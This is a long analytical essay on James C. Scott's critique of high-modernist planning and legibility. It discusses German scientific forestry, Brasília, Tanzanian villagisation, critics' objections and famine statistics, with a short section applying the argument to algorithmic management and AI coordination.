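# James C. Scott's critique of scientific management and high-modernist planning, and its relevance to algorithmic control

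## Scott's argument about legibility and high modernism

James C. Scott (1936–2024) was an American political scientist and anthropologist who taught for most of his career at Yale University. His early books dealt with peasants in Southeast Asia and how they quietly resist landlords and officials. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he turned to the officials. He asked why so many large and often well-meant plans for forests, farms, villages and cities failed, some of them with great loss of life. His answer is that the planners worked from a simplified model of what they governed and had the power to remake it to fit the model, and that the people affected could not stop them.

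Scott wrote mainly about governments, but his book also discusses factories, through the work of Frederick Taylor, the American engineer whose "scientific management" moved decisions about how to do a job from the worker to the manager. Scott's argument may extend to workplaces where software assigns, times and scores the work, depending on which of its several parts hold.

### Legibility

Scott's central term is legibility, the degree to which an outsider, such as a state or a head office, can read, count and compare what it governs. In *Vernaculars Cross-Dressed as Universals*, Scott (2009) illustrates it with a road near his farm in Connecticut. People in Durham call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call the same road the Durham Road. Each name gives locals the most useful fact about the road, where it goes. But Killingworth, Haddam, Madison and Meriden also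 have roads to Durham, and people there call each of those the Durham Road. A state repair crew sent to fill potholes on "the Durham Road" would have to ask which one. So the state's maps label the road between Durham and Guilford Route 77, and officials locate any stretch of it by telephone-pole numbers, milestones and town boundaries.

Without a map, nobody can tell from the number "Route 77" where the road leads. But Scott makes clear that the number is also useful, because it helps an ambulance crew find an injured driver.

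Scott illustrates the point with arithmetic on personal names. Suppose a town has 1,000 men who share eight given names evenly. England around 1700 was not far from this, since by the estimate he cites, eight names covered nearly ninety per cent of men. A constable looking for a particular Henry then has 125 Henrys to choose from. If every man has two names, each varying independently among the eight, there are 64 combinations and fifteen or sixteen men to each. With three names there are 512 combinations and about two men to each, so the constable picks the right one roughly half the time. Neighbours had no such difficulty because they already knew John-the-miller from John-on-the-hill. An outsider needs that detail recorded in a fixed form, and states settled on the inherited surname. Scott notes that a surname does little to distinguish men of the same generation, but it ties each man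 to his father and his children, which is mostly what a court or a tax office needs to know.

Scott returned to surnames in *The Trouble with the View from Above*, the lead essay of Cato Unbound's 2010 online symposium on his book. When Florence surveyed the people and property under its rule in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. Scott takes this gradient as a measure of how far the Florentine state reached. That may be partly right, but a larger town also has more people with the same first name to tell apart, which would produce some of the same gradient even without tax collection.

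Illegibility could also harm communities. Officials who could not see into a village had to go through a headman, a priest or a notary, who might profit handsomely from the position. Rulers who did not know what a district could pay tended to demand too much and provoke flight or revolt. The economist Brad DeLong, replying to Scott in the same symposium, used an example from late Roman times to argue that a state cannot protect people from local disorder if it cannot see them.

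### When counting changes the thing counted

Official measurements can change what they measure, as Scott shows with the French tax on doors and windows. Officials wanted to tax houses by size without the expense of measuring floors or the anger that indoor inspections would cause. They noticed that the number of openings was a nearly perfect guide to a house's size and that an assessor could count them from outside. Peasants responded by building and rebuilding their houses with as few openings as possible, so the count became a less reliable guide to size. The treasury could recover the lost revenue by raising the rate per opening, but the peasants still had to live in dark, smoky houses.

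Scott is loose with the details. In the Cato Unbound essay he dates the French window tax to the Directory (1795–1799) and its abolition to 1917, but a year earlier he had attributed the tax to the absolutist kings of the seventeenth century. In one account he asserts that it did lasting damage to rural health, while in the other he writes only that "one imagines" peasants choking on their own cooking fires. He gives no figures for either claim. The change in behaviour is better supported, because Britain had a similar tax. *The Window Tax* (2024), a study of the British tax, which lasted from 1696 to 1851 despite widespread protest, describes owners boarding up windows and builders putting up houses with very few, sometimes with none on entire floors.

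The French state changed how houses were built without intending to. It attached consequences to a convenient proxy for what it cared about, and people adjusted the proxy. In Scott's larger cases, officials deliberately reshape things to fit their measurements. German foresters in the eighteenth century, for example, replanted mixed woodland in rows of a single species that suited their timber tables.

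### Knowledge that fits the form, and knowledge that does not

Scott uses two Greek words to explain what such redesign loses. Techne is knowledge that a teacher can state exactly as general rules, like the proofs of geometry. Metis, a word associated with the cunning of Odysseus, is practical knowledge that people gain by experience in a particular place or job and that is hard to write down as rules. Examples include knowing how to steer a boat and knowing which neighbours will lend a horse.

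The example of the difference that most favours Scott is a planting rule. In *Two Cheers for Anarchism* (2012), he recalls advice that Squanto, a Native American, reportedly gave to English settlers in New England: plant maize when the oak leaves are the size of a squirrel's ear. An eighteenth-century farmer's almanac would instead name a date, or the first full moon in May, which is the same for coastal and inland farms and for sunny and shaded slopes. Oak leaves open in step with ground temperature, which is what matters to the seed, so Squanto's rule adjusts to each field.

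Squanto's rule is a slightly awkward example for the distinction, since it fits in a sentence and works in many places. It still belongs with metis because somebody has to go and look at an oak to apply it. The almanac maker could not look, and probably erred towards a late date for fear of frost, which is reasonable when the readers' fields are out of sight. Rules made at a distance tend to be cautious in this way, even when clever people make them.

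The same holds in factories. Scott writes that managers wanted perfect mechanical control of the assembly line but did not get it, partly because unions intervened and partly because every milling or stamping machine had its own quirks. A worker who knew one machine's quirks was valuable for that knowledge, which engineers' drawings did not include.

### High modernism and the four conditions

Legibility is a technique, while high modernism is Scott's name for a strong belief that experts can redesign society and nature from above on scientific principles. In the book's third chapter, *Authoritarian High Modernism*, he describes it as a "muscle-bound" version of the ordinary nineteenth-century belief in progress. His examples of high modernists come from across the political spectrum and include the architect Le Corbusier, Lenin, the Shah of Iran, the New York builder Robert Moses, the American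 defence secretary Robert McNamara, and Julius Nyerere, the Tanzanian president whose government moved peasants into planned villages.

Scott worries about how the premises of high modernism lead to one another. If science can give a single right answer to each social question, then inherited habits deserve no deference, and only the people who know the answer are fit to govern. Politics then looks like interference by the ignorant. People ordinarily discount a future benefit because it may never arrive, but a planner who is certain of the future has no reason to do so, and present sacrifices come to seem small beside the benefits they will bring.

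Scott calls his own account of the early modernists "grossly unfair" in one respect, because their enemies were often landlords, vested interests and popular prejudice, while the doctors and sanitary engineers among the modernists had knowledge that could save millions of lives. His chapter also describes a clear success of planning. Walther Rathenau, an industrialist whom the German government put in charge of raw materials in the First World War, planned their rationing so well that the army stayed in the field long after most observers expected collapse. Rathenau had a single urgent goal in wartime, and Scott accepts that in such a case there may be no alternative to planning.

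Belief on its own, then, does not produce a catastrophe. In the introduction to *Seeing Like a State* Scott names four conditions that have to come together:

1. The administrative ordering of nature and society, meaning the surveys, registers, standard measures and surnames that make people and places legible.
2. A high-modernist ideology.
3. An authoritarian state that is willing and able to use its full coercive power to carry out high-modernist designs.
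4. A prostrate civil society, too weak to resist.

Scott stresses that administrative ordering, taken alone, is an unremarkable tool of government, as necessary to a welfare state as to a despot. He is therefore not against maps. In 2012 he said that the same techniques serve equally well to deliver vaccinations and to round up a regime's enemies.

Scott does not always list four conditions. *Authoritarian High Modernism* lists three elements because it combines the ordering and the ideology into one "aspiration". The ideology supplies the desire, the modern state the means, and the incapacitated society the level ground on which to build. The version with four conditions is more useful for testing because it separates the ordering, as a tool, from the ambition of whoever uses it, since officials can keep excellent records without wanting to remake anyone.

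Scott also explains why the combination is rarer in liberal democracies. Citizens and officials there believe in a private sphere that the state may not enter. Liberal economists have taught that an economy is too complex for any administration to manage in detail. He considers working representative institutions most important, because a society can use them to make its objections felt before a scheme is complete. He borrows this point from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that a free press and elections prevent famines because rulers who ignore hunger lose office.

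### Four claims that can fail separately

Scott's argument contains at least four claims, and evidence for one may not support another. He presents them as a single story, though, and readers tend to accept or reject it as a whole.

1. Simplification discards information.
2. Forcing reality to match the simplified model destroys what kept it working.
3. Formal order depends on informal practice that it does not recognise.
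4. Disaster needs power without resistance.

Simplification discards information almost by definition. Scott notes that a city map showing every pothole would be useless, and that complaining that a map lacks detail "makes no sense unless it omits information necessary to its function." A simplification should therefore be judged by whether the missing information matters for its purpose. The name "Route 77" omits the road's destination, but an ambulance driver can still use it to reach a patient.

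The claim about forcing reality to match the model is causal and much riskier. Establishing it requires showing that a scheme failed because of what it removed, rather than because of bad weather, bad incentives or theft. Scott offers a useful comparison, though he makes little of it. Rubber trees in the Amazon basin grow scattered among other species, which limits the spread of disease. Planters who set them in close rows there lost them to blight within a few years. Dutch and British planters did relatively well with the same close rows in Southeast Asia, because most of the trees' pests were not brought there with them. In a monoculture, many units rely on one variety, rule or model, so one fault can strike all of them together. A monoculture is fragile in the sense that it works well under the conditions its designers planned for and fails badly outside them.

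Scott's best evidence that formal order depends on informal practice is the work-to-rule strike, in which employees follow every regulation exactly and production slows drastically. If the written rules fully described the work, following them would not slow it down. The claim would be false of any process that ran well on written instructions alone. Some kinds of work come fairly close to that, as Scott partly concedes about fast food.

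Scott's claim about disaster and resistance concerns necessary conditions, so a catastrophe of the kind he describes in a country with a free press, working courts and a strong opposition would be a serious objection to it, but a failed scheme under a dictator that did only modest harm would not. The claim also implies that equally ambitious schemes should do less damage where people can vote, strike, sue or leave. Testing this requires cases in which planners met opposition and cases in which they did not.

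### Simplification that must pay

Scott's argument always included private firms. *Authoritarian High Modernism* notes that the state has no monopoly on simplification, and that a timber company will also map its world according to its own purposes and use what power it has to make the map prevail. Scott concentrated on states because their claim to a monopoly on legitimate force made their maps the most transformative. In the Cato Unbound essay, which he wrote for a largely libertarian readership, he said more bluntly that large-scale capitalism is as much an agency of uniformity as the state is, except that "for capitalists, simplification must pay."

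Scott meant by this that the profit motive compels a tunnel vision that is, if anything, narrower than that of the early German foresters. Readers can easily take it as nearly the opposite, a reassurance that a firm whose model of the world is wrong loses money and stops. Both readings are partly right, and Henry Ford's career illustrates each.

At River Rouge, his car plant in Michigan, Ford controlled the building, the machines and the sequence of tasks, and standardisation worked, if with difficulty. Scott puts McDonald's restaurants in the same class. Head office fixes the position of the coolers and fryers, the cleaning routine and even the wrappers, so a district supervisor with a clipboard can score any branch against the ideal. Ford also bought a tract of Amazon forest roughly the size of Connecticut to grow rubber for his tyres, and there the close rows failed. His experts tried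 grafting one tree's canopy to another's trunk and both to a third tree's roots, the managers changed repeatedly, the workers rioted, and Ford gave up the plantation after spending millions. The loss did end the scheme, as the reassuring reading predicts, but only after Ford's wealth had let him persist for years.

Another limit of the need to make a profit is that it stops only the simplifications that lose the firm money. A simplification can make money for those who impose it while harming other people, as the French treasury's did. A worker harmed by one can at least resign, which a villager under forced resettlement could not, but how much that protects the worker depends on whether there is another job to go to.

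Donald Boudreaux, another participant in the symposium, pointed out that firms also gain from legibility in ways unrelated to control. Common standards let entrepreneurs who have never met work together over long distances, and he suggested that these standards may have helped the Industrial Revolution along. Scott would probably not disagree. In 2012 he listed space exploration, large transport networks, aircraft manufacture and epidemic control among the tasks for which tight central coordination can be the best available arrangement. He wrote that such schemes run into trouble when they depend on aspects of the natural world or human nature that the planners understand poorly.

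### Software as the new overseer

The four claims can apply to modern cases covered by three terms. The first, algorithmic management, is the use of software, with or without AI, to do part or all of what managers did: assigning work, monitoring it and evaluating it. Examples include a warehouse system that sends a picker to the next shelf, times the walk and reports slow walks to a supervisor, and an app that offers deliveries to couriers and ranks the couriers by how many they accept. The software can be simple, so a spreadsheet rule based on stopwatch times would qualify.

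Algorithmic control is the use of software to direct, score and sanction people, whether by employers or governments. One example is a welfare office whose software marks claims as suspect and stops the payments. This case is the closest to Scott's original subject, because the office that does the simplifying has the force of law behind it and claimants cannot go elsewhere.

AI-based coordination means using an AI system to divide and direct work among many people or AI agents. An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task with little supervision. For example, a model might split a programming job into pieces, assign them to a dozen agents and assemble the results, or it might draw up the day's schedule for a hospital ward.

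The first three claims carry over to these settings fairly easily. A courier's acceptance rate does not record the broken lift or the flooded street, and once pay depends on the rate, couriers have a reason to manage it, just as French peasants had a reason to brick up windows. The claim about resistance needs more adapting. For human workers, it concerns unions, courts, the labour market and overrides, which are decisions by workers or managers to depart from the software's recommendations. AI agents have no vote or union, and their nearest equivalent is probably being able to report that a plan does not fit their part of the job and have the coordinating system or a person change it.

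## Case histories: German forests, Brasília and Tanzania's planned villages

Scott's evidence consists mostly of case histories. He tells how a scheme began, what its designers left out and what happened afterwards, and he expects readers to recognise the pattern from one case to the next. The three best known are the replanting of German forests, the building of Brasília, and the removal of Tanzanian farmers into planned villages. They test his claims unevenly, since the first is mainly about trees, the second about a city that was dull to live in, and the third about the uprooting of millions of people.

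### The forest as a revenue figure

In the late eighteenth century the rulers of Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from their forests, and their officials feared that wood was running short. The usual method was to divide a forest into as many equal plots as a tree took years to mature, and to cut one plot each year. Income still varied widely because the large, valuable trees were spread unevenly among the plots.

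Scott describes how foresters replaced this rough method with a calculation. On a sample plot, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had several assistants walk abreast, marking each tree with a nail in one of five colours according to its size. Beckmann knew how many nails each man had started with, so he could subtract the leftovers to count the trees in each size class. Mathematicians then worked out the timber in a standard tree of each class, the *Normalbaum*, by treating the trunk as a cone, whose volume is a third of its base area times its height. A trunk 60 centimetres across at the base and 30 metres tall would hold about 2.8 cubic metres. Foresters multiplied the number of trees in each class by the volume of its standard tree and the price of wood, then added the five results to get the value of the forest. They checked the volumes against real trees and compiled tables of growth by age, so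 that an official could forecast the yield from an office.

The foresters had only been measuring forests, but they then began to plant ones that fitted the tables. They cleared the underbrush, cut the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. An inexperienced crew could manage such a forest with a few written rules, and timber merchants liked logs of uniform size. Foresters could also run something close to a controlled trial of a fertiliser, because the rows differed so little.

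German foresters first planted Norway spruce to restore exhausted woodland, but the first harvest paid so well that few owners went back to mixed forest. Nearby peasants immediately lost grazing, food and medicinal plants. The scheme worked very well for the owners during the first crop, which could last eighty years.

The problems appeared with the second crop. The first had drawn on soil built up over centuries by the old mixed forest, and the new forest did little to replace it because crews had removed the dead wood and litter that would have rotted into the ground. Many of the insects, birds and small mammals that help make soil disappeared with the litter. Trees of the same age and height were also more likely to blow down together in a storm, and insects that specialised in spruce had a continuous supply of food. Richard Plochmann, the forestry expert whom Scott quotes, put the loss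 of production at 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters tried to repair the damage by hanging nesting boxes for birds that had lost their hollow trees, and schoolchildren looked after transplanted ant colonies. Scott points out that the foresters still relied on a single species of conifer and did not restore the variety that had supported the birds and ants.

### How general was the decline?

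Plochmann's figure is that later crops of spruce yielded 20 to 30 percent less timber than the first, which Scott himself says grew unusually well. To show that the owners lost by planting spruce, Scott would need evidence that the old woodland would have yielded more than these later crops, and he gives none. He also writes that felling had badly degraded many of the old forests before the planting began. The economist Paul Seabright, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books in 1999, complained that Scott was coy about whether Germany would have been better off without scientific forestry.

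Scott adds that a new word, *Waldsterben* (forest death), entered German to describe the worst cases. But Germans took up the word around 1980, when they feared that acid rain was killing their forests, so it is poor evidence about the effects of spruce planting.

Historians also disagree about the shortage that started the reform, and McManus (1999) sets out two positions in *Histories of Forestry*. Henry Lowood, on whom Scott relies, traces the new forestry to the aftermath of the Seven Years' War (1756–63), when a small group of Prussian officials realised that a growing population and industry would need much more wood. Joachim Radkau thinks that they may have overstated the damage, because the worst felling was beside roads and rivers, where travellers saw it. He also notes that foresters had a very bad public image in the eighteenth century but became one of the most respected professions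 in the nineteenth.

Foresters were arguing about single-species planting much earlier than Scott's readers might guess. By the 1880s some in Germany were warning that single-species stands bred disease and exhausted the soil. In 1922, after touring the Continent, the Swedish forest scientist Henrik Hesselman told Swedish readers that a "biological" forestry had begun to displace the "mathematical" kind, which he blamed for lifeless and unprofitable rows of trees. Hesselman worked for a state institute and wanted the highest possible yields. He recommended clear-cutting only in Sweden's boreal region, the northern conifer belt that covers most of the country, because the soils elsewhere were different. For him, rational forestry meant fitting the method to the site. *The Magic Of One* (2011), an essay on German farming and forestry, goes further and holds that there was "never a scientific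 theory of monoculture but merely a practice".

If so, the planted forest is a better example of legibility than of high modernism. Many owners planted spruce because it was profitable, and scientists were among those who objected. Their objections had little effect for a long time, though, because even if the critics had persuaded foresters in 1885, the spruce already planted would probably still have been standing in 1950.

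The relationship between bureaucratic and commercial logic was also less simple than Scott suggests when he writes that the two were the same here. The German forester Franz Heske, writing in 1938, said that most of his colleagues had refused to adopt soil rent theory, which treated a tree as capital paying rent on its land and recommended felling it as soon as replanting became more profitable. They kept to longer rotations to secure a lasting supply. McManus warns that Heske's praise of German forestry dates from the Nazi years and should be read critically. Even so, the dispute suggests that state foresters could plan further ahead than market incentives encouraged.

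### The spruce dieback since 2018

Drought and bark beetles have since damaged the spruce forests on a large scale. In *Waldökosystembericht 2026 der Wald-Allianz*, Ibisch, Welle and colleagues (2026) surveyed the whole country by satellite for an alliance of forestry and environmental groups. They found at least 600,000 hectares of damage in ten years, about 5 per cent of Germany's forest. The area newly damaged each year grew from 2018 to a peak of about 107,000 hectares in 2022, fell until 2024 and has since risen again. Conifer plantations made up 80 per cent of the damaged area. Since conifers cover a little over half of the forest, a hectare of conifers was three to four times as likely to be damaged as a hectare of broadleaf trees.

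Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022) quotes an article in *Science* in which the journalist Gabriel Popkin named climate change as the trigger. This does not count against Scott's argument. He compares a mixed forest to a merchant's fleet of differently built ships, some of which should survive whatever weather they meet. No forester in 1850 could have planned for the summers after 2018, and the case for planting several species rests on the fact that foresters cannot foresee such conditions.

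But the survey compares kinds of tree, whereas Scott's argument is about growing different kinds together. Spruce suits cool, wet places, and foresters planted much of it in lowlands where drought would have threatened it whatever grew nearby. A better test would compare spruce in pure stands with spruce growing among other trees on similar soil through the same dry years.

Broadleaf trees are in trouble too. Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Umwelt in BW* (2026) reported record damage in Baden-Württemberg, with beech badly hit, and Berger (2026), in *NRW-Zustandsbericht 2026*, reported that beech and oak were suffering most in North Rhine-Westphalia. This fits awkwardly with the satellite survey's finding, also noted in Clean Energy Wire's *Germany to “future-proof” its increasingly fragile forests* (2026), that native broadleaf forests have proved relatively resilient. The results probably differ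 partly because the states' reports grade the crowns of sampled trees, while the satellites detect stands that have gone. Much of the worst-hit spruce has already disappeared, so it can no longer appear in either as a sick tree.

The agriculture minister, Alois Rainer, has promised a national concept for forest policy by the end of 2027. Torsten Welle, who co-led the satellite survey, warned that forests "cannot simply be transformed", even into more varied ones.

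### Brasília, a city without street corners

Scott compares Brasília with the planted forest. The city's planners followed Le Corbusier in giving each district one function, for much the same reason that foresters grew one kind of tree. A planner can rank two road designs by speed and cost if the road exists only to move cars, but has no single measure for ranking them if people also want to stroll, trade and play there.

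Juscelino Kubitschek, Brazil's president from 1956 to 1961, championed the new capital, Brasília, and Lucio Costa won the design competition in 1957 with very rough sketches. The site was almost 1,000 kilometres from Rio de Janeiro and had no existing city. The state controlled all the land, so the planners did not have to bargain with landowners. They put government, homes, shops and entertainment in separate zones connected by roads for motor traffic. Housing was organised into *superquadra*, groups of apartment buildings with about 360 flats and 1,500 to 2,500 residents. Each had its own nursery and primary school, and every four *superquadra* shared a secondary school, a cinema and a social club. The plan allowed 25 square metres of green space per resident, UNESCO's recommended ideal.

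The anthropologist James Holston, whose study Scott draws on heavily, recorded the first residents' complaints that Brasília had no street corners. In Rio or São Paulo a person could go out with no purpose and run into friends, but in Brasília people had to arrange to meet and usually needed a car. The first generation named the feeling *brasilite*, as if it were an illness. "In Brasília, there is only house and work," some said. Holston also asked a class of nine-year-olds, most of whom lived in the apartment blocks, to draw "home". All of them drew a separate house with a pitched roof and a door in the middle.

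Jane Jacobs, an American writer on cities, had attacked planning of this kind in a 1961 book. She argued that the most interesting neighbourhoods look messy because they work through many small local decisions. Homes, bars, workshops and offices on one street bring people out at different hours, and those people keep the shops in business and watch the pavement. A planner who sorts the same buildings into zones gets a tidier map but loses the overlap that made them useful to one another.

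Holston's evidence supports Jacobs's mechanism, since residents said they missed the street corner. It is weaker as a measure of harm. Nine-year-olds in a São Paulo apartment block might well have drawn the same pitched-roofed house, and Scott mentions no comparison group. The residents were also comparing a city only a few years old with some of the liveliest in the world. Scott grants that Brasília had no traffic jams, and that its founders kept land speculation and rent gouging off the site. He also thinks the city would not have worked without an "informal Brasília" outside the official plans.

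Brasília is also a weak test of whether disaster requires power without resistance. An elected president built it, and the harm was modest, as Scott would expect in a democracy. But the planners faced little resistance from residents because nobody lived there yet, and a spacious capital for civil servants would probably not have caused a catastrophe under a dictator either.

### Villages by order

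Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, wanted scattered farming families to live in villages, where the government could provide schools, clinics and piped water, and where they would eventually farm collectively with tractors. He made this official policy in 1967 and at first spoke against using force, but few people moved. In December 1973 he made village living compulsory, and over the next three years officials moved about five million people, in a country of about sixteen million.

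Officials worked from a standard picture of a modern village, with houses close together in straight lines along a road and single-crop blocks of fields outside. For the trial run in the dry Dodoma region in 1970, planning teams had one day for each village, and the national campaign stretched them further. They often chose sites near main roads because these were easy to reach and supervise. In one district Nyerere himself found "one long street of houses stretching for miles". Militia and soldiers supplied the transport. Officials told people that only those who moved peacefully would get famine relief, and they burned many of the empty houses so nobody could go back.

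The harm came from where the villages stood. About 60 per cent of them were on semi-arid land that could not support permanent cultivation, so families walked long distances to fields that could. Farmers and herders had previously spread out and shifted their plots as the soil and rain allowed. Once gathered in one place, they used up the nearest firewood and overworked the nearest land, and crowded herds pass on disease more easily than scattered ones. One specialist had warned that concentrating people and animals without some new technology would cause erosion and dust bowls.

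Tanzania had to import huge quantities of food from 1973 to 1975, at a cost of 1.2 billion shillings. Nyerere said the money would have bought a cow for every family in the country. Scott attributes the shortfall to the campaign, which must have disrupted planting and harvesting. But Nyerere gave his order only in December 1973, so the national campaign cannot explain the 1973 imports. East Africa also suffered drought in these years, and world grain prices rose steeply. The campaign could still have had a large effect in 1974 and 1975, but the dates don't show how large it was.

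Villagers limited the damage by doing less than the plan required. The plan divided each village into sections and cells of ten households, with each cell responsible for its own strip of the communal field. Villagers put their effort into their private plots instead, and village leaders did not like to fine their neighbours for it. The communal area was typically far smaller than the official returns claimed. Many villages eventually split the common field into household shares of about half an acre, and some villagers left at the first opportunity. This is good evidence for Scott's claim that formal order depends on informal practice, because the private plots, which the plan neglected, were feeding the people who were supposed to be working on the communal field.

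Two comparisons within Tanzania are more informative than the national totals. The first is with West Lake and Kilimanjaro, which officials largely spared. Farmers there already lived close together and grew export crops that the treasury needed, and the two regions supplied a disproportionate share of senior bureaucrats. The campaign was therefore mildest where people had influence and the government had most to lose, as Scott's argument about resistance implies. The second is with the Ruvuma Development Association, a group of fifteen communal villages that young activists had founded from 1960 on. Nyerere held one of them up as a model, and neighbours envied its school and its milling cooperative. When the government ordered each family to grow an acre of tobacco, the villagers protested because they considered it unprofitable. In 1968 the ruling party banned the association and took its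 assets. Scott concedes that the villages had so much outside support that nobody can say whether they would have paid their way, but the ban shows that the party wanted control more than it wanted communal farming.

All four of Scott's conditions held in Tanzania, yet nothing there approached the death toll of Soviet collectivization. This is consistent with a theory of necessary conditions, but the theory cannot explain why one such scheme kills millions and another does not. Tanzania's government bought food abroad when its farms failed, which may have affected the death toll more than anything about the villages.

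### What counts as failure

Seabright opened his review with the story of a couple who bought land in the Languedoc in the early 1970s with no experience of wine-making. They took the advice of two professors that the land's climate was ideal in theory, and they followed the textbook. Critics compared their first declared vintage with the great wines of Bordeaux. Seabright finds that people who hear the start of this story expect it to end badly, and he suspects that Scott shares their preference for stories in which the experts fail.

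Seabright's main objection is that Scott uses "fail" in two senses. A scheme can fail by delivering less than its keenest supporters hoped, as nearly every scheme does, or by leaving people worse off than if nobody had tried it. Seabright thinks Scott slides from the first sense to the second by placing very different cases side by side. Soviet collectivization failed in the second sense. Scientific agriculture has had serious environmental problems, but it has also fed a great many people, and Seabright attributes the worst disappointments in Africa more to political and social disasters than to the science. The three cases in this section differ in much the same way.

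| Case | What the planners wanted | What they got | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| German forests | Steady timber income | About a century of good yields, then a fall of 20 to 30 per cent in pure spruce | Peasants at once, owners much later |
| Brasília | A healthy, orderly capital | Most of it | Residents, in isolation and monotony |
| Tanzanian villages | Services and higher output | Villages, but disrupted farming and heavy food imports | The people moved, in lost homes and harvests |

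Of the three schemes, only Tanzania's planned villages clearly failed by their designers' own standards and harmed the people they were meant to help within a few years. The German forests succeeded for their owners for several human generations, and whether they failed after that depends on a comparison that nobody has made.

Seabright also complains that Scott leaves out the successes of simplified, general knowledge. He writes that modern hygiene and public health account for almost all of the fall in infant mortality, and that Italy's rate on the eve of the Second World War was as high as Uganda's in the 1990s. Smallpox is an even clearer example, and a relevant one because Scott cites variolation, the older practice of deliberately infecting people with a little smallpox to protect them, as an achievement of practical knowledge. The World Health Organization estimates that 10 to 15 million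 people a year were still catching smallpox in 1967, when it stepped up its campaign against the disease. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign was unusually uniform, with health workers everywhere using one freeze-dried vaccine and one type of forked needle, which a villager could learn to use in minutes.

The campaign was not run entirely from above, though. Its managers had set out to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of each population, a target that suited the head office. They found that they could stop the disease faster by locating each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it, and for that they needed villagers to tell them who was ill. The campaign therefore relied on local knowledge as well as the general knowledge behind the vaccine. Scott could cite this reliance in his favour, since he argues roughly this in his introduction, where he objects only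 to planning that shuts out local know-how. Seabright answers that Scott adds such qualifications from time to time and then goes back to lamenting the failures as though they were all alike. Judging by the book's chapter list, Seabright is right about the emphasis. But the qualification in the introduction is part of the argument, and critics who say that Scott opposes all planning have not read it carefully.

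### Who hides from the state

Brad DeLong's objection, in his 2010 reply to Scott, is about what happens in places that officials cannot see. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, had placed the book in the Austrian economists' long quarrel with central planning, but in 2010 he sided with the emperor Justinian. In 542 Justinian complained that powerful men were hiring away soldiers whom the state had trained and equipped for the frontier, and keeping them on private estates. Anoup, a tenant of the great landlord Flavius Apion, had borrowed 15 gold coins and his cattle had died, so he wrote to beg Apion for mercy. Anoup was legally a free man with a contract, but in the letter he calls himself a slave and reminds his "kind lord" that his forefathers served the family too.

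DeLong's explanation is that a landlord with private soldiers could have a tenant beaten, and both men knew it. The emperor's officials could not see into the estate, and Anoup does not sound freer as a result. DeLong therefore answers "perhaps" and "sometimes" to the idea that local arrangements protect people from a blundering state. He also grants that a state with a clear view of society can turn on it. Apion's other role complicates the example, because he also headed Justinian's bureaucracy, and better records would have passed through the hands of the man they incriminated.

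Scott replied in Cato Unbound that he does not defend all local knowledge and practice, because they often include oppression, and he adopted DeLong's "sometimes". He repeated that legibility can serve good or bad ends. In his account, early Malay states began as pirate bands that fought for control of a river mouth. The winners learned that boats would stop coming if they robbed every one, so they charged a toll instead and drove off other pirates. The strongman thus became the state, and a villager would have had little reason to prefer either.

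This concedes DeLong's point without explaining how to tell a community that protects its members from one that traps them. The difference also matters in a firm. When head office cannot see how a depot is run, staff can arrange the work sensibly, but the supervisor can also give the good shifts to friends.

### What chosen cases can establish

A case history can show that a mechanism exists. Scott's account of the German forests describes how clearing litter and planting a single species could weaken a later crop of trees, and foresters observed each step. In Tanzania, a rule for siting villages near roads put farmers far from usable land. Designers of similar schemes have reason to check for the same chain of events.

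Scott's cases can't show how often simplification leads to disaster, because he chose schemes that went wrong. Suppose that 200 large schemes all use simplified models, as any large scheme must, and 20 end in disaster. A writer who studies six of the disasters will find simplification in every one and may conclude that it is dangerous, although the 180 other schemes used simplified models too. To learn whether simplification raises the risk, the writer would have to compare schemes that simplified more with schemes that simplified less, including those forgotten because they worked.

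Scott's method of studying disasters is better suited to his claim that disaster requires power without resistance, because a disaster that happened without such power would be a counterexample. This test works only if it covers every disaster of the kind, including those that seem unlikely to fit the claim. A condition present almost everywhere, as maps and registers are in modern states, will pass the test without explaining why disasters happen.

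Testing the claim also requires cases in which planners met organised opposition. An early draft of Scott's book included one, a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American government's scheme of dams and regional development, which he describes as the United States' own high-modernist experiment. He cut the study because the book was too long.

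## Statistical studies of famines under central planning

The two deadliest famines of the twentieth century, in China in 1959–61 and in the Soviet Union in 1932–33, struck countries whose governments controlled the grain harvest. In both famines, provinces under the same leaders and much the same rules lost very different shares of their people, so economists can compare them to study why some were hit harder.

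### Why the better farmland starved

The Chinese famine came during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise the country rapidly. The state had merged family farms into collectives, banned private grain stores and food markets, and stopped peasants from moving. Each autumn officials took a quota of grain for the cities, export and reserves, and villagers lived on the rest. In 1959 grain output per head fell by about 15 per cent, while the state's share of the harvest rose from 19 to 24 per cent. Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million.

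Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculated that a smaller harvest and a larger state share of it could not by themselves explain so many deaths. They subtracted what the state took from the output of 19 provinces and divided the remainder among the rural population, which gave 2,329 calories per person per day in 1959. They put the average need at 1,871 calories for heavy work and healthy growth, and at 804 for bare survival. The survival figure looks low for people who had to live on it for months, and villages also needed some of the grain for seed and animals. Even so, the countryside as a whole seems to have had enough food to avoid a famine on this scale, so some places must have had far less than the average.

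In ordinary years, a province's death rate had no relation to its grain output per head. During the famine, deaths were higher in provinces that produced more grain per head, and 10 per cent more grain per head went with roughly 1.4 per cent more deaths. If crop failure alone had caused the famine, deaths would have been higher where output was lower.

False statistics could have produced this result, because officials exaggerated harvests during the Leap and may have exaggerated most where the famine was worst. Meng and colleagues therefore estimated each province's output from its weather, soil, land area and rural population, using the relationship that held in normal years, and found the same pattern. They also found it when they compared counties within the same province, using the number of survivors to measure the famine's severity. In the 1990 census, people born around the famine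 years were unusually scarce in counties with good growing conditions.

Meng and colleagues also considered whether officials in the fertile provinces were more fanatical. They compared several signs of zeal, such as the share of people eating in communal dining halls and the scale of the 1957 political purge, and found that the fertile provinces were, if anything, less zealous.

### The arithmetic of a fixed quota

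Their explanation is that the government set each region's quota before the harvest and did not change it afterwards. It based the quota on past output and aimed to take everything above what the region needed for food and for the next year's farming. Fertile regions therefore owed a larger share of their output as well as a larger amount.

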